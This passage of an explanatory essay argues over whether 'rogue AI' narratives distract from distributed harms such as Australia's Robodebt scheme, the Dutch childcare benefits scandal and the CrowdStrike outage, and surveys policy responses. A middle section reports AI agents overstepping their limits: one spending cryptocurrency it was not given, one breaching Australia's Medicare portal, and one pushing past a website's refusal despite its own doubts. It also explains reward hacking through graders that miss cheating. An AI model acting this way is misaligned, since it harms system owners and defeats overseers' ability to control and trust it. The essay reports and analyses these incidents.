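AI can also lengthen the working day. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who used AI at work worked 90 minutes more a day than people who did not. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the longer hours, because people with too much to do may be the first to try it. Not every change is for the worse. The small business owners Newport interviewed used AI to write simple programs for their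 own operations, which changed some tasks but made few people superfluous.

There is much less evidence on automated management than on layoffs. The Portside article describes the tools and the motives for using them, but not how many people work under them or how much harm they do. Payroll records can't fill this gap, because they don't show whether software is setting a worker a faster pace each month. Researchers would need to follow workers as their employers introduce such systems and record their pace, injuries, hours and freedom to refuse a task.

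Merchant's emphasis has moved in this direction. He told Charter, a publication about work, that he sees the threat from AI less as the sudden disappearance of jobs than as the "particular set of logics" it gives to management. On that view, someone who still has a job in ten years may nonetheless be worse off because of automation.

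## Harms on record from automated systems

A public inquiry can demand officials' emails and question officials under oath, so it can find out who made a decision and what they knew at the time. Payroll records don't show this. Few cases of distributed harm are as well documented as Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated welfare programme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

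### How averaging created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. A computer compared the income people had reported to the department with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department wanted to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years and had probably found most of the real overpayments.

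Before Robodebt, a person reviewed the file and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients themselves had to go online and explain the difference between the income they had reported and the employer's figure, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier. If they didn't respond, or their explanation was rejected, the computer divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as their income for each one.

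Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next 13. They correctly report that they have no income while on benefits. Their pay for the year is A$26,000, and averaging spreads it over all 26 fortnights:

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Under an invented, simplified rule, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone who earns A$1,000 in a fortnight loses A$450 of benefit.

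| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay according to averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | No claim | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, raising the demand to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

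Every figure in this calculation was correct, and the employer and the claimant had both reported the right total. Averaging the pay over the 13 fortnights of work would have given A$2,000 a fortnight and no debt. The department often used the employment dates that employers supplied, but those dates could be wrong. Even with correct dates, an average doesn't show what someone earned each fortnight if their hours changed from week to week.

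Averaging income works for people with steady pay, but few benefit recipients had it. The Conversation reported government data for 2010–11 to 2018–19 showing that under 3% of people on youth payments and around 5% of people on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. More than 80% of the others had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

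The method was also unlawful, because the law set people's entitlement fortnight by fortnight. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explained that an annual figure can't establish what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

### Warnings that changed nothing

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, reports that the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal difficulty. The proposal stated that there would be no change to how the department assessed income.

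A pilot then found that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned interventions could be expected to lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers went ahead with Robodebt and judged it by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. This is close to what Paul Christiano feared from machine learning, an institution that pursues whatever it can count, although Robodebt used simple division instead of machine learning.

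By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that the computer was producing incorrect debts. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, but they did not address the incorrect debts. The employee also said that staff were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

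The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that could have ended the scheme. Officials misled the Ombudsman's office about the 2014 advice, and in April 2017 it concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal ruled against averaging in many individual cases. The department could lose one of these cases and continue with the others. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions so that other claimants could learn of them.

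The inquiry also knew of people who had died by suicide after receiving debts under the scheme. A death might lead to an internal review of that person's case, but neither department thoroughly reviewed the scheme in response.

Harm from software can go unnoticed because each office sees only a few errors. That explains part of Robodebt, since recipients got their letters separately and many must have assumed the mistake was their own. It doesn't explain the behaviour of senior officials, who had the pilot results, the legal advice and the complaints. The harm lasted as long as it did largely because they concealed what they knew, and that concealment could also have deceived a public with no interest in killer robots.

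### Repayment and blame

The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. Eight days later the Federal Court, in a case brought by the recipient Deanna Amato, declared with the government's consent that the department had no proper basis for the debt it had claimed from her.

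The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Other counts of victims are higher. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reported that more than 400,000 people had unlawful debts, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 class action settlement at A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, so adding the settlement to the refunds would count the refunds twice. Only A$112 million was new compensation, or A$280 each before legal costs if shared equally among 400,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers went back to court with evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered.

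While Robodebt was running, blame tended to fall on the people who received the letters. According to a summary from Australia's foreign affairs department (DFAT), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that welfare fraud was tiny, although ministers had given the opposite impression for years. She told politicians to abandon the "narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient". If any villain helped to hide the scheme, it was the benefit cheat. Immigrants and foreign competitors played a similar part in arguments about job loss.

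Holmes's report blamed ministers, senior officials and the bodies that should have stopped them. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary prepared at Australia's banking regulator, quotes her on the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly within the meaning of the law. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a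 criminal trial.

A distributed harm can include serious wrongdoing by individuals. Removing Withnell or Wilson might have changed the outcome, but neither of them alone designed the scheme, approved it and sent out the demands.

The scheme's name is also relevant to the argument about personification. The department called it the Online Compliance Intervention, while the nickname "Robodebt" refers to a robot. The inquiry still blamed people. The nickname may even have helped by giving hundreds of thousands of people who had received separate letters a shared name for what had happened to them. This is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that "robo" distracted them from the department.

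### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose whom officials investigated, but a harsh rule caused most of the harm. The tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs. For more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded back far more than they owed, and some lost their homes or marriages as a result.

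From 2013 the authority scored applications with a risk model that learned from earlier cases. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two parents with identical claims could receive different scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator concluded that the authority's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

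A high score led to a check and did not itself create a debt. The debts became ruinous because the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent had received €12,000 and could not prove that they had paid €300 of their own share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials also investigated entire childcare agencies and suspected all their clients, so many families would have been caught even without a score.

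The algorithm was only partly responsible for ruining these families. If the authority had chosen which parents to check by lottery instead, it would have spread the checks more fairly but still bankrupted people over small mistakes. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month.

### Shared software and dirty air

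Infrastructure failures can cause harm within an hour, much faster than benefit scandals, which develop over years. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, and the computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

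Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. These devices mattered so much because airlines, banks and hospitals had all chosen the same product and so were exposed to the same error. Each could defend its choice, since a well-known security program is usually safer than an obscure one.

The harm from CrowdStrike's update was obvious without an inquiry because, as Susan Leigh Star observed, people notice infrastructure when it breaks. They also quickly blamed a company rather than a robot. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, which replied that Delta's own systems explained why it had recovered more slowly than other airlines. The update came from one company, but the size of the loss also depended on how each customer had prepared.

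The AI company xAI built a data centre named Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and generated much of its electricity on site with gas turbines. Luccioni and LaCroix describe it as the first data centre to rely heavily on such "behind-the-meter" power, which lets a company start up without waiting years for a grid connection. They report that other operators have since copied this approach, and that pollution from the turbines led to protests and legal action.

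Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. The county issued a permit for 15 that July. The turbines' effect on air quality is disputed. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but critics pointed out that the tests did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived.

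Peak pollution can rise without the average rising, and neither figure measures how many people became ill. The neighbourhood already had a refinery and other industry nearby. Even if the turbines cause more asthma attacks, a doctor can't tell a patient that a turbine caused theirs, so the victims are hard to identify even though the company and its machines are known. Epidemiologists would have to compare illness near the site with illness in similar places over several years.

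### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Several incidents in 2026 centred more directly on a machine's own behaviour. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI systems, mostly agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI often found out months later. In one case an agent spent cryptocurrency that the testers had not given it. Researchers call such behaviour misalignment.

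Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task on medical spending, and the breach occurred early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

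This timeline supports Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint about the Hugging Face incident, that talk of "rogue" agents hides a company's security failures. OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and let it reach live websites. The company then took almost eight weeks to record the breach and another four to warn Australia. It has since taken the fairly ordinary security measure of blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

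However, good security would not fix the underlying problem that the agent did something nobody had asked it to do. In another of the 19 cases, a government website refused an agent's request for hospital data. The agent's written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether it would be ethical to continue, but the agent continued. An ordinary download program with the same internet access would have stopped at the refusal. Companies also can't solve the problem by keeping every agent offline, because customers want agents that can use websites for them. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its systems at full speed for much longer.

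Forlini also reports an explanation from Yoshua Bengio that helps reconcile the two views. During training, an automated grader scores an agent's work. If the agent cheats and the grader misses it, the grader rewards the agent, which becomes more likely to cheat again. On this account the misbehaviour is real, but it comes from a training process that OpenAI designed, so calling the agent misaligned does not excuse the company.

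Robodebt's software did what officials wanted it to do, so better methods for making machines follow instructions would not have helped its victims. A legal check on the Cabinet submission might have protected them, but it would not stop an agent that ignores a refusal.

### Two Australian cases compared

The agency that caused the harm in Robodebt also suffered the Medicare breach. This agency, the Department of Human Services, later became Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal.

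| | Robodebt | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| **People harmed** | About 381,000 received refunds, and several deaths by suicide followed debt notices | None known; OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records |
| **Time to recognition** | Legal warning before launch; public criticism after about 18 months; end of debts based on averaging alone after more than four years | OpenAI recorded it within 54 days and told the government after 83 |
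| **Who got the blame** | First the recipients, later ministers and senior officials | Mainly OpenAI, also its "rogue" agent and Australia's cyber defences |
| **Official response** | Refunds, an apology in 2020, a Royal Commission in 2022 with 57 recommendations, and compensation | A review with 18 recommendations, a planned AI safety regulator and possible new criminal offences |

Critics of robot stories could point to the government's quick reaction to the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Yet his government accepted all 18 recommendations within two months of OpenAI's email. By contrast, nearly three years passed between the end of averaging and the Royal Commission on Robodebt. Some coverage also treated the breach as something out of a film, as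 in The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026).

Both harms were current when they came to light, so the difference in speed can't reflect a preference for future dangers over present ones. But the cases differ in much more than whether a machine caused the harm. In Robodebt the government would have had to investigate itself, and its officials were hiding evidence. After the breach the government could criticise a foreign company that had admitted what happened and apologised. The Royal Commission had to wait until an election removed the party responsible for the scheme. AI was also a much bigger political issue by 2026 than when Robodebt began.

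An earlier data theft suggests that governments may respond quickly even when no robot is involved. In October 2022, human criminals stole data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer, shortly after a similar theft from the telephone company Optus. By the end of November, parliament had raised the maximum fines for serious privacy breaches. Governments may simply react faster to break-ins than to their own bad rules.

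The official response to the breach also fits poorly with the idea that a machine villain takes the blame off its makers. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) called the agent "rogue", but the measures it describes would impose duties and financial penalties on AI companies. One proposed offence would punish a company that failed to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The government's own weaknesses also drew some attention. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that the breach had exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences.

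Robodebt shows that an automated system can do enormous harm without having aims of its own, and the Medicare breach shows that an agent can break into a government system without being instructed to. Two cases from one country are not enough to estimate how often such things happen. Both cases also became famous, and a faulty benefits rule that nobody has challenged would not appear in a comparison like this one.

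### What incident databases count

Researchers often use databases of AI incidents to estimate how common these harms are, but an incident is easier to record if it happened on a particular day. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) adopted an engineering definition of failure as an event in which a system does not perform its expected function, as distinct from an error, which is a standing condition that may lead to a failure. Robodebt's averaging rule is hard to count as a failure under this definition, because the software did what its owners expected.

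Their own list is broader than the definition and includes biased hiring software, a program that gave Starbucks staff erratic shifts, and censorship software that worked as intended. Such a list can evidently include slow or systemic harm if a researcher looks for it. But someone has to know about the harm first, and decide where one case ends and the next begins.

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707, with a date in June 2026 and a one-line description. A discrete event like this fits the format easily. The database also has an entry for Robodebt, a distributed harm, but counting entries gives a breach with no known victims the same weight as a scheme that sent false debts to hundreds of thousands of people. If each false debt were counted as a separate incident, Robodebt would dominate the total.

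The number of entries also depends on who looks for incidents and discloses them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and the public can read about 19 cases because the company chose to publish them. Other companies may have similar cases that they haven't found or disclosed. The departments behind Robodebt had damaging evidence from the pilot onwards but didn't disclose it. A rise in recorded agent incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are checking more carefully, or both.

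Researchers could measure the bias by collecting harms from automated systems from sources that don't depend on news about AI, such as court judgments, auditors' reports and ombudsmen's findings. They would sort these harms into single events and standing faults, then check how many of each appear in an incident database. If the database contained 40 out of 50 events but only 10 out of 50 faults, it would have recorded events at four times the rate of faults. This method would still miss harms that no court, auditor or ombudsman had found.

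## What governments and funders have acted on

Stories about dangerous machines could mislead governments and research funders even if they don't mislead the public. Crawford and Calo made an early version of this argument in *Nature* in 2016, after helping to organise four White House workshops on AI. They wrote that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to study how those systems affect people over the long term. They asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying these effects.

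One example is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most people but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The program had learned from records of people who needed further care, and patients with asthma rarely appeared in those records because the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care.

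Crawford and Calo gave no figures on research spending, so they identified a gap without showing what caused it. They also criticized the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, which people had begun to apply to driverless cars. They thought it left out larger questions, such as whether the money for those cars should go to public transport. The trolley problem has no robot villain, and companies were already testing the cars, so a debate can distract people from larger questions without involving a villain or the distant future.

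In a June 2023 editorial, Nature also argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argued that this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both claims could be true even if, as Hoes and Gilardi found, headlines about extinction don't noticeably reduce people's concern about present harms.

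Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between documented harms and speculative risks. They argue that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023, gave priority to speculative catastrophes. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories. Their review is good evidence that researchers had written a great deal about present harms, but they did not count what governments discussed, so it does not measure the gap itself.

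Most of these critics contrast the future with the present. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, come closer to contrasting villains with systems, since they want attention to move from AI's worst possible consequences to how it is embedded in society. People who worry about catastrophe make the opposite complaint. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls for more lobbying because policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks".

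### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles, interviews and blog posts. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
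2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better, since its success could have both attracted investors and alarmed people. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

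They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates but point out that powerful industries usually are, and that tobacco and energy companies gained influence while playing down risks. The complaint about access has some support. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society did. That figure doesn't show that fear of extinction helped industry get those meetings.

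They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model unacceptable. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted people to talk about catastrophe.

Their evidence on politicians comes mainly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025, however, he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots.

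They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about a takeover might consider that a waste of effort.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They are right about the evidence, but their reconstruction of the argument requires four effects to occur together, whereas critics need only one that diverts attention. If a ministry moved its only AI expert from benefits software to catastrophic risk, that would be distraction even if investment and lobbying had stayed the same.

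### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial directly. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Since extinction would kill eight billion, Price thinks the acceptable risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million. Even that chance of extinction amounts, on average, to 800 deaths:

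8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800

Price argues that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a reply to the objection that anyone could demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, which the editorial came close to doing. It doesn't answer the editorial's complaint about who benefits from the discussion, because a real danger can still be useful to the companies that warn of it. It also doesn't favour stories with a villain, since a slow loss of human influence that ended in extinction would meet Price's standard as easily as a robot uprising. Price wants governments to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, but his principle alone isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

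### Five indicators from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an online analysis from late 2023 that compared five indicators before and after that spring's surge of alarm about extinction. Its author works in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about catastrophe than to their critics, and considered each indicator weak on its own.

The first indicator was policy. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. Britain's summit fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four round tables on risk covered extinction-related subjects. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

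The second was Google searches. The author estimated how search interest in other topics changed when interest in AI catastrophe rose, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The effects are in standard deviations, so a rise of 0.3 would take a topic from the middle of its usual range to a level higher than about 62% of its values.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
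| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The author named copyright as the one possible exception to the finding that interest in present harms had not fallen, but the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. Neither result is strong evidence of distraction, because the method can't separate the effect of talk of extinction from the effect of other news. If novelists sue an AI company in a week when few people are discussing extinction, searches for copyright rise, and the method treats this as a sign that talk of extinction had been reducing them. The author acknowledged that the causal model was inaccurate.

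Third, well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it. Fourth, their organisations continued to raise money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years. Its annual support nearly quadrupled, from $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

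Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these before the alarm spread. Funding for present harms can also grow while its share of the total shrinks. If it doubled from $10 million to $20 million while funding for catastrophe rose from $10 million to $80 million, its share would fall from half to a fifth. Whether catastrophe drew money away from present harms depends on where the extra $70 million would otherwise have gone.

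The fifth indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where campaigners rarely complain that climate change distracts people from air pollution. The author doubted this comparison because few environmentalists care only about present harms. The author also suggested that perhaps more of them should complain, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

The author found some reason to think that attention to extinction had not yet reduced attention to present harms. The author also thought that the main disagreement was over how speculative the risks are, rather than their timing. This adds a third contrast, between more and less speculative risks, to those between villain and system and between later and now.

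Events since 2023 offer a rough test of whether talk of extinction was crowding out present harms. If it was, those harms should have received more attention as that talk faded. Brookings, an American think tank, reported that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. But the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's order, including its parts on civil rights. Governments that stopped talking about catastrophe seem to have turned to investment and competition instead. A change of president explains much of the American shift, so this is only one suggestive case.

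Private funders continued to support work on present harms. In October 2025, ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI. Campaigners who warn of catastrophe also made progress. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Neither development shows whether one cause gained at the other's expense.

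### The harms that recent measures address

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with both kinds of harm. It bans some uses of AI and sets rules for "high-risk" uses, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that companies talked about future risks during the negotiations to make present ones seem smaller, but the final law still covers present risks.

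The Act also regulates "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that could spread widely and seriously affect the EU's market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions both models that copy themselves and harmful bias, so the legal term covers robot-villain scenarios as well as distributed harms.

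Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, because it relied on simple division. This supports Luccioni and LaCroix's complaint about the word "AI" better than speeches about extinction do, since a law meant to regulate AI can fail to cover one of the best-documented harms from automation because the program was too simple.

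In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, while the duties for the largest models had applied since that August. The Commission said that technical standards were late and companies needed simpler rules, though critics could see the difference in timing as proof that regulators put catastrophic risks first.

The American bill closest to a robot villain story is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that can match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. It would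 penalize people and companies that break the law, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sounds similar but is much milder. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical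 controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The promises are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Auditors who each examine one company's models may catch a bias or a tendency to ignore instructions, but they are unlikely to notice harm spread across many employers, like the repeated rejections in the pymetrics records.

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, targets automated decisions about people. Nguyen and colleagues report that in discrimination cases involving such decisions, it divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The law assigns no fault to the machine, unlike in the first stage of their experiment with mock jurors.

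New EU rules on product liability apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a medical app will have to prove that the app was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume it. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a person with a false benefit debt could not use them to recover the money.

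| Measure | Main harms | Who must act or pay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unfair decisions, unsafe uses and large-scale risks from the most capable models | Developers and deployers | In force, with duties starting in stages |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control to future AI | Developers and a new federal agency | Bill before Congress |
| White House Accord | Unsafe models | Six companies | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December |
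| Colorado's law | Discrimination in automated decisions | Developers and deployers | Enacted |
| EU product liability | Injury, damaged property and lost data | Manufacturers and some other businesses | Applies to products sold after 9 December |

All five measures place duties on people or organisations rather than on machines, whatever the public thinks of rogue machines. The two that became law most recently concern ordinary harms to individuals. Governments have also acted on physical infrastructure through the moratoria on data centres. But a list of prominent measures can't show how much effort went into each, and one well-staffed regulator may achieve more than several unenforced laws.

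### The president and the film

The best-known story about fiction influencing AI policy concerns Biden's executive order. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

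Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. Drezner collected headlines that went further in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, including one in which Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film. That can't be right, because Biden was already discussing AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film came out in July.

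The original report gives better evidence for other influences. Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of sound, and Boak and O'Brien write that this led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. The order included a provision on labelling. It also required reports on powerful models, including any that could escape human control through deception, much like the Entity. But researchers had warned of this for years, so the film isn't needed to explain why the requirement was included.

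Stanley's *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI* cites the anecdote as proof that fiction affects high-level decisions. The essay argues that dramatic stories hide AI's use of energy, water and badly paid labour. The order is an awkward example for that argument, because it included protections for workers and civil rights.

An older case has a much clearer chain of events. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. Days later he asked his most senior general whether someone could break into such computers. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was worse than Reagan thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film prompted Reagan's question, but the government acted only after officials had confirmed the danger. A story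 about a dangerous machine also led the government to examine its own infrastructure, the opposite of what critics of such stories would expect.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even the *WarGames* case doesn't show that the United States would have neglected computer security without the film, since real break-ins might have prompted a similar directive a year later. The influence of films on AI policy is harder to isolate, because ChatGPT, its more powerful successors and the warnings about extinction all arrived within about six months, and any of them could have led to a law. Nobody can observe how governments would have responded to these events if the Terminator films had never been made.

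Published laws and grants also leave out what governments and funders decided not to do. If officials dropped a plan to audit benefits software to staff a team on catastrophic risk, the evidence would be in rejected proposals, staffing plans and emails. Public inquiries such as the Robodebt commission can obtain these, but usually only after a scandal. Foundations could help by publicly listing the applications they rejected and why.

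Parliamentary records are easier to get. Researchers could count questions about automated welfare decisions in the months before and after a wave of alarm, such as the one that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If those questions fell from 20 a month to 10 while other questions about welfare held steady, that would suggest the alarm had displaced them. To learn whether the focus on a villain caused the drop, researchers would need to compare several waves of alarm about machines that had already done harm, like the agent in the Medicare breach, with others about a future catastrophe with no single machine behind it.
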